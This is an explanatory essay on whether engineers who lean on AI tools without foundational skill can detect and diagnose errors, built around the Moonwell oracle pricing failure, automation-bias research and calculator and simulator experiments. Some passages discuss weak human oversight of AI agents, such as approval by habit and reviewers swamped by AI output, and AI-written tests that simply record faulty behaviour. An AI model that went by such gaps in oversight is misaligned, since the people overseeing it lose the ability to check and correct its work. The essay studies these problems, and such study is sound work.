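# Can engineers who rely on AI tools without foundational domain skill detect and diagnose failures?

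## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Engineers increasingly use AI tools for calculation, design and programming, and check the results themselves. People disagree about whether someone can do that checking without foundational domain skill, meaning enough working knowledge of a field's principles and methods to predict roughly, without the tool, what a correct result looks like. A structural engineer with this skill can estimate the depth of a beam before opening any software, and a programmer with it knows what a function should return for a simple input. Those who think checkers need this skill argue that nobody can recognise a wrong answer without some idea of the right one.

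### A pricing error at Moonwell

In February 2026, a fault in AI-assisted code left Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, with $1.78 million of bad debt. Moonwell's users deposit one currency as collateral and borrow another, and programs on a blockchain hold the deposits and enforce the terms. A component called an oracle supplies the prices those programs use to value the collateral. Protos reported in *DeFi, meet Claude* that a Moonwell developer submitted the faulty change to the oracle with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as co-author.

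The change affected cbETH, a token that represents a holding of the cryptocurrency ether. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and Protos's figures imply an ether price of about $1,960. The dollar price should therefore have come from a multiplication:

1.12 ether per cbETH × $1,960 per ether ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

The code left out the second factor, so the oracle reported a price of $1.12, and loans with ample collateral appeared to have almost none. Outsiders may pay off such a loan and take its collateral, and people and trading bots hurried to do so. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the market price.

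Three separate tasks followed. Detection is noticing that a result or system is wrong, and Moonwell's monitoring software did this once the code was live. Diagnosis is finding what is wrong and why, so that someone can correct it. Moonwell's team traced the fault to the missing conversion into dollars. Correction is the repair itself, and it was the slow part because any change to the oracle had to go through a five-day vote and waiting period that nobody could bypass. The team capped new borrowing and deposits in the meantime, but outsiders kept seizing collateral from existing loans.

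The tasks call for different knowledge. Anyone who knew the rough price of ether could have seen that $1.12 was absurd. Explaining the number required some understanding of how the oracle calculates a price from two others. Even people who fully understood it had to wait five days. A study that asks people only whether an answer is right or wrong therefore measures detection, not whether they could have found the cause.

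A developer's lack of knowledge may not fully explain the Moonwell loss. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the loss to faulty code that an AI system co-wrote. But according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed Claude later conceded that senior developers could have made the same mistake, and faulted the project's testing instead. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy also pointed to testing. He said that an automated test suite catches such errors whoever writes the code, and that Claude can write the tests, but Moonwell had no test for whether a price was plausible. Observers also noticed that the developer's public profile showed more than 1,000 saved changes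 in a week, or about one every ten minutes around the clock, which leaves little time to read them.

### Three kinds of engineer

Neither news account establishes what the Moonwell developer knew about price feeds. This matters because a person could miss the same error if they never learned the subject, learned it and forgot it, or knew it but didn't use it.

A case from structural engineering illustrates the first kind. Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228* describes how a surveyor asked a chartered engineer to check the design of some retaining walls, 1.2 metres high. The designer had no qualification in civil or structural engineering and had relied solely on a computer program, which produced more than 40 pages of output. The engineer found that the designer had got the bending moment on the walls wrong and that the walls could overturn. The program was conventional software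 with no AI in it, but the designer was in the same position as an engineer who relies on AI without foundational skill, because neither has the knowledge needed to judge the output.

Tools can also produce engineers who lack foundational skill. Failure to acquire skill means never gaining a skill because a tool did the work that normally teaches it. Day (2026), in *Young coders lack the experience to spot when AI's getting it wrong*, describes graduates who prompt AI models quickly but struggle to debug code or to tell a good set of tests from a poor one. Day blames courses and early projects in which students skip the coding that used to teach these skills. He is a consultant writing an opinion piece and offers no data, so his claim is better read as a hypothesis to test.

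Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. An engineer who designed floor slabs by hand for ten years and has only used software since may no longer be able to design them by hand, and may not have noticed. On a single test, this engineer can get the same result as one who never learned. A researcher therefore needs a record of what the person could do before to show deskilling.

The third engineer has the knowledge but does not use it. Psychologists have two terms for this. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or failing to act because none was given, instead of checking for oneself. An engineer shows it by accepting a beam size because the program proposed it, or by overlooking an overloaded column because the program gave no warning. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it is usually right. An engineer can be complacent for years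 without harm, until the system produces a bad result.

The knowledge that goes unused in such cases is often simple. A reasonableness check compares a computed result with an independent estimate, limit or principle. Suppose an engineer runs a finite element analysis of a concrete floor, in which software computes the stresses by dividing the floor into many small pieces and solving for all of them together. The floor measures 6 by 8 metres and carries 10 kilonewtons on each square metre, so the supports must carry a total of 480 kilonewtons. If the output shows them carrying 48, the engineer has used one line of arithmetic to detect an error. The engineer must still diagnose the cause, which might be that somebody entered a load in the wrong units or left most of it out. The check would not detect supports modelled in the wrong places, because the total would still be 480. To catch that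 mistake, the engineer needs a second estimate, such as one from the textbook formula for bending in a simple span.

Engineers do skip these steps. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a slab that was built with less than half the reinforcement it needed because of an error in the computer model. The slab cracked and needed significant strengthening. Nobody had checked the model or compared its output with a basic hand calculation, and no experienced engineer had overseen the final drawings. Even an estimate that was off by a quarter would have exposed a shortfall that large. The list of missing checks doesn't show whether the people involved were unable to make that estimate or simply didn't make it.

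Evidence about one of these engineers may not apply to the others. If experienced professionals overlook errors when a tool makes a confident recommendation, we learn about their attention and trust, but little about what a novice could have seen by looking hard. If students who learn with AI later fail a test without it, we cannot conclude anything about people who learned thirty years ago. The remedies also differ. Someone who never learned needs teaching, and someone who forgot needs practice. Someone who knows but does not look may need more time, or a rule that requires a hand calculation before anyone signs the drawings.

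### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers need two numbers to measure how good a checker is. For example, an engineer might review 100 calculations from an AI tool, 10 of which are wrong.

| | Engineer flags it as wrong | Engineer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Result is wrong (10) | 8 hits | 2 misses |
| Result is right (90) | 9 false alarms | 81 correct acceptances |

The hit rate is the share of wrong results that a checker flags as wrong, in this example 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that a checker flags as wrong, here 9 out of 90, or 10 percent. Either rate alone can mislead. An engineer who flags every result has a perfect hit rate but is useless as a checker. Accepting every result would be the right call 90 times in 100, but it would catch no errors. Knowledge of the subject should widen the gap between the two rates, whereas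 a warning to "be careful" may only make people flag more results, both correct and wrong.

The table also helps explain why checking gets harder as tools get better. In the example, 8 of the engineer's 17 flags point to a real error. Suppose the tool improves until only 1 result in 100 is wrong, while the engineer's skill stays the same. Among 1,000 results, the engineer catches 8 of the 10 errors but also flags 99 correct results, so only about 7 flags in 100 are justified. An engineer whose suspicions are nearly always wrong has some reason to stop acting on them, which is one way to become complacent.

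Diagnosis does not appear in the table at all. An engineer who rejects a wrong calculation for a mistaken reason still scores a hit.

### How much engineering work AI does in late 2026

Anthropic, which sells the AI tool Claude, filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026 that included figures on its own software development. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports from the amended version of 2 November that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Ducellier (2026) also chose the share of code for the headline of *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*. In the three months to the end of September, the average amount of code added per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who wanted to read every new line, as a careful reviewer might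 have done in 2024, would have to read about 45 times as much.

Writing code is only part of building software, though. Anthropic said Claude leads about a quarter of the work on its next models, as KSL reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. People still lead the rest. Anthropic has early access to its own models and strong reasons to use them, so its figures are probably at the high end of how much engineers do with AI.

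METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures how long a task models can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's "50% time horizon" as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that, on METR's original plot, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that were more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. It found that capabilities were still improving rapidly and were becoming harder to measure.

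On tasks at the horizon, the model fails half the time, so someone has to tell the successes from the failures. METR can do this for tasks with answers it can check, but an engineer working on a new bridge or payment system may have no such answer. The gains are also smaller on tasks without checkable answers. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

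Researchers also disagree about how well the horizon describes ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI on real tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, so success on long benchmark tasks evidently does not translate directly into success on long tasks at work.

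Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for the share of civil, mechanical and electrical engineering work done by AI. The nearest figure concerns digital tools in general. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Digital reflections* draws on a review of more than 900 reports to CROSS, a confidential scheme through which engineers report safety concerns. Digital processes played a part in 43 percent of them, and calculation errors accounted for 22 percent. These are shares of reported problems, so they do not measure how much work engineers do with software or AI.

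The Institution of Structural Engineers clearly expects its members to use AI. Its guidance on prompting language models advises them to tell the model which responsibilities remain human, because these models cannot reliably perform calculations. That reason is weakening, since the same guidance lists writing programs among the things models do well, and a program can do the calculation. It can still start from the wrong load, however. For now, most of the direct evidence on AI comes from software, where a developer can often test a result in seconds and undo it the same day. Engineers cannot test or undo a concrete slab that quickly, so findings about code need some care before anyone applies them to structures.

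### What each kind of evidence can show

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher plants the errors and can therefore count hits and false alarms. By assigning people at random to work with or without a tool, the researcher can also identify what caused a difference between the groups. But these experiments are less realistic because the tasks are short and the participants, often students, usually know they are being tested. In studies of learning, researchers follow people for longer and then take the tool away. These studies can show failure to acquire skill and, if the researchers measured ability at the start, deskilling.

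Accident and outage reports cover real systems with money or lives at stake, and a good one reconstructs who noticed what, and when. But investigators write them only after something has failed. Errors that an engineer catches before they cause a failure leave no report, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from these reports.

Repository records, the logs that software projects keep of every change, cover far more work than any experiment could. Researchers can use them to learn how often developers later repair or reverse AI-written code, but not what those developers understood when they accepted it. Researchers can ask engineers about this in surveys, but the accuracy of the answers depends on how well engineers know their own habits.

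Trials of teaching come closest to the practical problem, because they test whether instruction makes engineers better at recognising wrong results. Tests of automated checking help determine whether engineers need this skill at all. The most demanding form of automated checking is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program or design has a stated property. Such a proof could have ruled out Moonwell's error, but only if somebody had thought to specify that Moonwell's price for cbETH must stay close to the market price.

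## Why oversight is said to require domain knowledge

The argument that checkers need domain knowledge has four premises:

1. Tools make errors that do not announce themselves.
2. To notice such an error, a checker needs an expectation of the result that does not come from the output itself.
3. That expectation comes from the checker's own knowledge of the field.
4. To find the cause, the checker also needs a causal model of the thing built, meaning an understanding of how its parts affect one another.

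If all four premises hold, an engineer without foundational skill will miss errors, as the designer of the retaining walls did, and will struggle to explain those that others find. But each premise fits some errors better than others.

### Errors that look like correct work

Engineers without domain knowledge can still detect some errors. Code with a syntax error will not run, and structural software usually stops if a model lacks the supports to hold it up.

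AI tools also make errors that are harder to notice. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, contrasts generative AI with calculators, which are reliable at arithmetic and do nothing else. Generative AI answers almost any question fluently and does not indicate where it stops being reliable. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, quotes a similar complaint from Pete Hodgson, head of technology at Tribe AI, that bugs in AI-written code are harder to find "because everything looks so thorough and professional."

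LeadDev's 2026 survey doesn't show a large effect on review time. 29 percent of respondents said code reviews with AI took longer, 24 percent said they saved time and 47 percent saw no change. This could mean that there are few hidden bugs, or that reviewers aren't looking any harder for them.

### Where the expectation comes from

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, states a strong version of the second premise: a reviewer can identify an error in an AI system's analysis only by already knowing the correct analysis or deriving it independently.

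That claim is too strong for much of engineering. An engineer who knows that the supports of a floor must carry 480 kilonewtons can reject an output of 48 without knowing any of the stresses. The engineer only needs to know a condition that every correct answer must meet. Some conditions require almost no knowledge of the field, such as that a probability cannot exceed one or that the items in a bill of materials must add up to the total. But many wrong answers also meet such loose conditions, and setting tighter ones takes more knowledge.

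The checker also need not know the expected value from memory. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators watching a chemical process whose correct readings change from minute to minute need to know what the readings should be, and that they could get this from special training or a special display. Similarly, a Moonwell reviewer could have looked up the market price of cbETH, but would still have had to realise that it was the right thing to compare with the oracle's output.

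Knowledge matters more for diagnosing a fault than for detecting it. Bainbridge cited research on training operators to find faults in industrial plants. Simple pictures of a control panel were enough to teach people to recognise some faults, but did not prepare them to handle unknown faults or choose how to respond. People can therefore learn to detect a fault without learning to diagnose it.

A programmer can get part of the way to a diagnosis without a causal model by undoing recent changes one at a time until the fault disappears. This identifies the change that introduced the fault, but it doesn't show why the change was wrong or whether a repair will break something else. A structural engineer can't use this method to diagnose a cracked slab.

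### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the best-known account of how automation can deprive people of the knowledge they need to oversee it. Her subject was industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She wrote that designers may see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so operators keep the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for doing them.

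The operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though they are out of practice.

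Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. In her view, classroom teaching without practical exercises would not replace this experience. She also reported a concern that automated plants of the time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. In the terms used here, the first generation faces deskilling and the next faces failure to acquire skill.

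Monitoring has its own problems. Studies of attention had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers could require operators to write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task."

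Her remedies included having operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, and it concerns people who may have minutes or seconds to act. She noted that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. An engineer reviewing a beam design can usually stop, read a textbook and return the next day, so the findings about attention and reaction apply less directly. Her point about practice still applies, because a textbook is of limited use to someone who has never worked through its problems.

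*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), a review published forty years later, concluded that her warnings still apply and listed new difficulties, among them that people struggle to understand how an AI system works and where its limits are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement. A person supervising an agent has to keep up with plans and actions that come faster than anyone can read them, and may end up approving each request by habit. People who learn a task with an agent may never gain the foundational skills needed to take over from it.

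Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. They also predict that people will not adjust because agents are changing too quickly. Much of their evidence for declining skill comes from users' own reports and studies of other tasks, such as essay writing.

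### Why AI-written code is hard to review

In May 2026, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argued in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it.

Without AI, a programmer has to understand unfamiliar code before making a substantial change to it, because otherwise the change will probably fail. Spinellis calls this a control gate. An AI tool can write a change that passes the project's automated tests even if the programmer understands none of it, so nothing stops a programmer who wrongly believes they understand it.

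A reviewer has to judge both the code and their own understanding of it, and people tend to misjudge their own understanding. Spinellis cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate it because they would need the same skill to see their mistakes. He also cites the illusion of explanatory depth. Researchers asked people to explain how devices such as sewing machines, can openers and photocopiers work, and found that people understood them much less well than they had thought. The gap was larger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories. Osano cites similar research in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material was only weakly related to how well they had understood it.

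Spinellis also expects AI's faults to be harder for reviewers to spot than human ones. A programmer might make a mistake through a slip, forgetfulness or overconfidence, and a reviewer who thinks about the problem differently may notice it. A language model builds code from likely continuations, so its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. Automation bias makes this worse, because reviewers who trust the tool too much may accept a duplicated routine or overlook a missing test.

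Spinellis did not measure how well people review AI-written code. The research he cites on explanations used household devices and machines, and he suggests only that it could well apply to software. The control gate was never fully effective either, since programmers could always copy working code they did not understand. But his argument implies that junior programmers will accept more faulty AI-written code than senior ones, which researchers can test. He advises reviewers to be more vigilant, though reviewers who lack knowledge may only raise more false alarms.

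### Checking can be easier than producing

One objection is that people can often check work they could not have done. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. He also points out that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works.

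A layperson can see that a site's photographs load, but not whether it stores passwords safely or can handle ten times as many users. Wei himself notes that checking work is not always faster than producing it. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), reviewing another person's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing one, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning before judging it.

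Osano's distinction between bounded and unbounded checks explains much of this variation. A bounded check confirms an answer without redoing the work. For example, a student who could not have solved an equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see whether both sides match. An unbounded check requires nearly the knowledge needed to do the work, as when a student must decide whether a population grows exponentially or levels off, or whether a step in a proof is valid. Osano cites research in which undergraduates were often poor at judging whether a proof was valid and relied on features such as its format and symbols. He proposes that students give AI only work whose results they can verify independently.

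In engineering, adding up the loads on a floor is a bounded check, but deciding whether the model has the right loads and supports is not. Even the bounded check requires the engineer to know that the supports must carry the whole load.

AI models provide some evidence that checking a solution is easier than writing one. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test based on difficult mathematics problems, had three models write solutions and then judge each step of their own work. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would be right about exactly the share of steps it had written correctly, so only the amount above that share indicates skill at checking.

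When a problem has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that the producer needs to find only one correct answer, while the checker may have to judge an answer close to the boundary between right and wrong. This is often true of engineering design. An unsure designer can choose a beam that is plainly deep enough, but someone checking a slender beam has to work out whether it is strong enough.

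### Tests and other tools can supply the expectation

A second objection is that someone must know what result to expect, but it need not be the person checking. Wei observes that reading code for errors is tedious, but that anyone with a thorough set of tests can check it quickly. The tests contain the expected answers, so the person running them does not need to know the subject.

Someone or something still has to decide what the test should expect. AI tools can write tests, but they may take the expected answers from the code they are testing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI-generated tests tended to record what a program did instead of what it should have done. A test written this way from Moonwell's faulty code would have expected a price of $1.12 and passed. In its own work on code, the paper found that the most common failure was a specification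 with an invented requirement.

A tool with access to market prices could have written a better test. So the objection refutes the claim that every checker needs domain knowledge. An organisation can put that knowledge into tests or machine-checked proofs that people who know much less can run. But those people are unlikely to notice if a test is wrong or missing, just as Bainbridge's operators might not notice a broken alarm.

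### Rarer errors can be harder to notice

A third objection is that tools make fewer errors every year, so the checker's ability matters less. Whether this is true depends on three quantities:

undetected errors = volume × error rate × (1 − hit rate)

The following numbers are invented. They compare an early tool with a later one that makes a fifth as many errors per change but writes ten times as many changes.

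| | Changes | Error rate | Hit rate | Undetected errors | Undetected errors per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tool | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Later tool | 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 70 | 0.7 |

Each change is safer with the later tool, but seven times as many errors get through. At the earlier hit rate of 80 percent, 20 errors would have got through, and the reviewers would have needed a hit rate of 90 percent to keep the number at 10. Volume can grow quickly in practice. Each engineer at Anthropic adds about 45 times as much code as in 2024, so the error rate per line would have to fall to a forty-fifth of its old level to keep the number of errors constant.

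There is evidence that people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when an automated system was less reliable. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of them, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. Taking the majority vote of seven students did not help at that proportion, because most students missed the same kind of cell. Students missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The size of the effect may be quite different for engineers reading calculations.

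People can trust a tool too little even as it becomes more reliable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automated aids as the aids improved, but still less than the improvement justified, so they discarded correct results.

A lower hit rate can even be a sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise the total time lost to checking, repairs and undetected errors. In his example, the worker needs an average of 5 minutes of searching to find an error that is there. Repairing it takes 10 minutes, while an error that escapes costs 600. The worker should check until the chance of an error remaining in the draft falls to this level:

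5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

If 5 percent of drafts contain an error, the worker spends about nine minutes checking each draft and catches 83 percent of the errors. If 1 percent do, the worker spends about 50 seconds and catches 15 percent. About 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error in both cases, so the better tool saves time but does not improve the finished work. The finished work improves only when the tool's error rate falls below 0.85 percent, at which point the worker stops checking.

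In this model, the checker's knowledge affects how long it takes to find an error. Suppose a worker who knows little about the subject needs 50 minutes on average instead of 5. The error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile then rises to about 8.5 percent, so this worker should not check a tool that errs 5 percent of the time. The model may still overestimate the worker, because it assumes that anyone who looks for long enough will find the error.

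The worker also has to know the tool's error rate. Lijo tested the effect of underestimating it, using AI reviewers instead of people. Reviewers who were told that errors occurred one-tenth as often as they really did checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than correctly informed reviewers. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, while the correctly informed reviewers let none through.

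### Necessary and sufficient knowledge

People who say oversight requires domain knowledge can mean that a checker needs it to catch errors, or that a checker who has it will catch them. The second claim is much easier to refute, because one experienced engineer who overlooks an obvious error is enough to disprove it. Complacency appears in experts as well as novices, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which experts relied too much on AI. To refute the first claim, someone would have to show that people without domain knowledge can reliably catch errors that are not obvious.

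*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively. The person must be able to change the system's behavior or its effects, know enough about the situation, be able to control their own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk. Moonwell's team, for example, had the knowledge but could not change the oracle quickly.

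Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that detection depends on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the overseer's ability. A better-educated reviewer will not help much if nobody could reasonably see the error in the output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, and reports its conclusion that people largely cannot do what these policies require.

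Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the amount of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They call approval without comprehension "meaningless" and propose that independent auditors ask developers to explain selected pieces of work without help from AI. The standard applies to the team as a whole, so no one person has to understand everything. Developers also don't have to explain the root causes of an AI model's behaviour, which experts in the field often cannot do.

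The knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require is also narrower than foundational domain skill. An overseer has to know that a risk exists and which action would reduce it. A good alarm with clear instructions can give someone with little training this knowledge, if its designers anticipated the fault. Foundational skill is hardest to replace when they did not, because the overseer then has to work out from principles what the system should be doing.

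## Experiments with calculators, decision aids and simulators

Long before engineers had AI tools, researchers were testing whether people notice a tool's mistakes. In some of the simplest experiments, participants use a calculator that gives wrong answers and take a separate test of mathematical knowledge, which shows whether those who know more also catch more of the errors.

### A calculator that gives wrong answers

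*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) reports three such experiments with undergraduates at two American universities. The researchers told the students they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students solved a series of problems with an on-screen calculator and no time limit. They also took a 28-question test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

In the first experiment, 120 of the 240 students had a calculator that worked. The other 120 had one that added 15 percent to the answers to two of the six problems.

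One of these problems was 1994 minus 1942. The correct answer is 52, but the faulty calculator showed 60. A student could have caught this by looking at the last digits, since 4 minus 2 is 2, so the answer must end in 2. Adding 60 back to 1942 would also have exposed the error, because it gives 2002 instead of 1994. A rough estimate might not have been enough, since someone expecting "about 50" could easily accept 60.

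The researchers counted students as suspicious if they saw the wrong answer but entered the right one, or if they typed the whole problem in at least twice. Only 20 of the 94 students who used the faulty calculator for the subtraction problem did either. On the other problem, 6,766 divided by 12, the calculator showed 648 instead of 563.83, and 8 of 109 users were suspicious. Retyping was a sign of doubt and not just a habit, since fewer than 2 percent of students with a working calculator retyped the subtraction and none retyped the division.

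At the end of the experiment, 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator reported being suspicious of it. Others may have had doubts they didn't report, because the researchers invited general feedback and did not ask about the calculator. The counts for each problem also leave out students who did not use the calculator for that problem. Some of them presumably worked out the answer in their heads, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to a wrong answer from the calculator.

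The researchers then ran pilot tests with larger errors of 30, 60, 90 and 120 percent. Only the 120 percent errors made students much more suspicious, so the researchers used errors of that size in a second experiment with 120 students. They also added two problems on which the calculator's answer violated a basic rule of arithmetic. It gave a negative answer to −9 × −7, and it gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, although the product of two positive numbers below one is also below one. The third experiment repeated the second with 122 students and offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card.

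The table gives the share of calculator users who showed suspicion. The second and third experiments used the same wrong answers.

| Problem | Correct answer | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 21% (shown 60) | 61% (shown 114) | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 7% (shown 648) | 15% (shown about 1,240) | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | not used | 58% (shown −63) | 39% |
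| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | not used | 26% (shown 3.45) | 38% |

Many students accepted answers that were far off. A student could have rejected 1,240 for the division by noticing that 12 times 1,000 is far more than 6,766, but most did not. The results did not support the researchers' expectation that students would notice broken rules more often than answers of the wrong size. The gift card did not make students more suspicious overall, although students in the third experiment scored higher on the numeracy test.

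Whether the numbers described something familiar mattered more. Half of the students saw only the subtraction, while the others were told that their grandmother was born in 1942 and asked her age in 1994. In the second and third experiments, students with word problems were more likely to become suspicious. LaCour and colleagues compared all three experiments and found that the larger error had little effect on its own and raised suspicion mainly among students with word problems. A student can doubt that a grandmother is 114 without doing the subtraction, just as people could doubt Moonwell's price without reading its code.

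Students with higher numeracy scores were more likely to become suspicious in all three experiments. In the first, each extra point on the test was associated with about 22 percent higher odds of suspicion. The standard deviation of the scores was about 4.5 points. If a student had a 20 percent chance of becoming suspicious, one who scored 4.5 points higher would have a chance of about 38 percent by the first experiment's estimate and about 30 percent by the second's. So even students with above-average scores would often have accepted the wrong answer.

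More numerate students may also have been more careful or better at tests in general. The researchers did not teach anyone arithmetic, so they could not tell whether teaching it would have helped students catch more errors. Numeracy also had no detectable effect on whether students used the calculator, so those who could easily have worked out −9 × −7 themselves seem to have been as willing as anyone to use it.

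Students also had to simplify −5.25², this time with a calculator that worked properly. By convention the squaring comes before the minus sign, so the answer is about −27.6. Only 7 of the 120 students in the second experiment got it right. Most squared 5.25 and gave a positive answer, apparently because they thought that two minus signs would cancel. These students needed to know the rule, and watching the calculator more closely would not have helped them because they wrongly expected a positive number.

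### Supervising a simulated life-support system

Nobody had told the students that the calculator might be wrong. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulator of a control room operator's work to study people who had received such a warning. In the simulator, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), a spacecraft's life-support system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, an alarm comes on and an automated aid proposes a diagnosis.

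The operator can accept the diagnosis or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds, so the researchers know which readings each person looked at. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. Operators must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, which leaves less attention for checking the diagnosis.

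Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this simulator in an experiment with 24 people. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. Manzey and colleagues report that when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21 percent of participants followed it. These participants had generally already been checking its diagnoses less than the rest.

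Practice with one kind of failure may not help with another. In a companion experiment the same year (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned 23 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice. In the test, the aid detected nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice that fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with missed alarms. The two groups performed about equally well at the next missed alarm, so experiencing one in the test had apparently helped as much as the special training.

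The last fault in the test set off the alarm as usual, but the diagnosis was wrong. 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had learned to watch for missing alarms still trusted the diagnoses. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. Each group had only about a dozen members, so the exact percentages could easily differ in a larger study.

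A larger experiment makes it less likely that some of the students followed the wrong diagnosis simply because they didn't know how to check it. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported on 88 engineering students who had spent about four hours learning the system, including how to diagnose seven faults without the aid. The researchers tested them on another day and admitted only those who passed. They then introduced the aid, told the students it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis.

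The aid gave half of the 88 students one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 44 who had already seen it fail, 2 followed the final diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in a row made no significant difference. All the students had shown that they could diagnose faults themselves, so the gap between the groups probably comes from what they expected of the aid.

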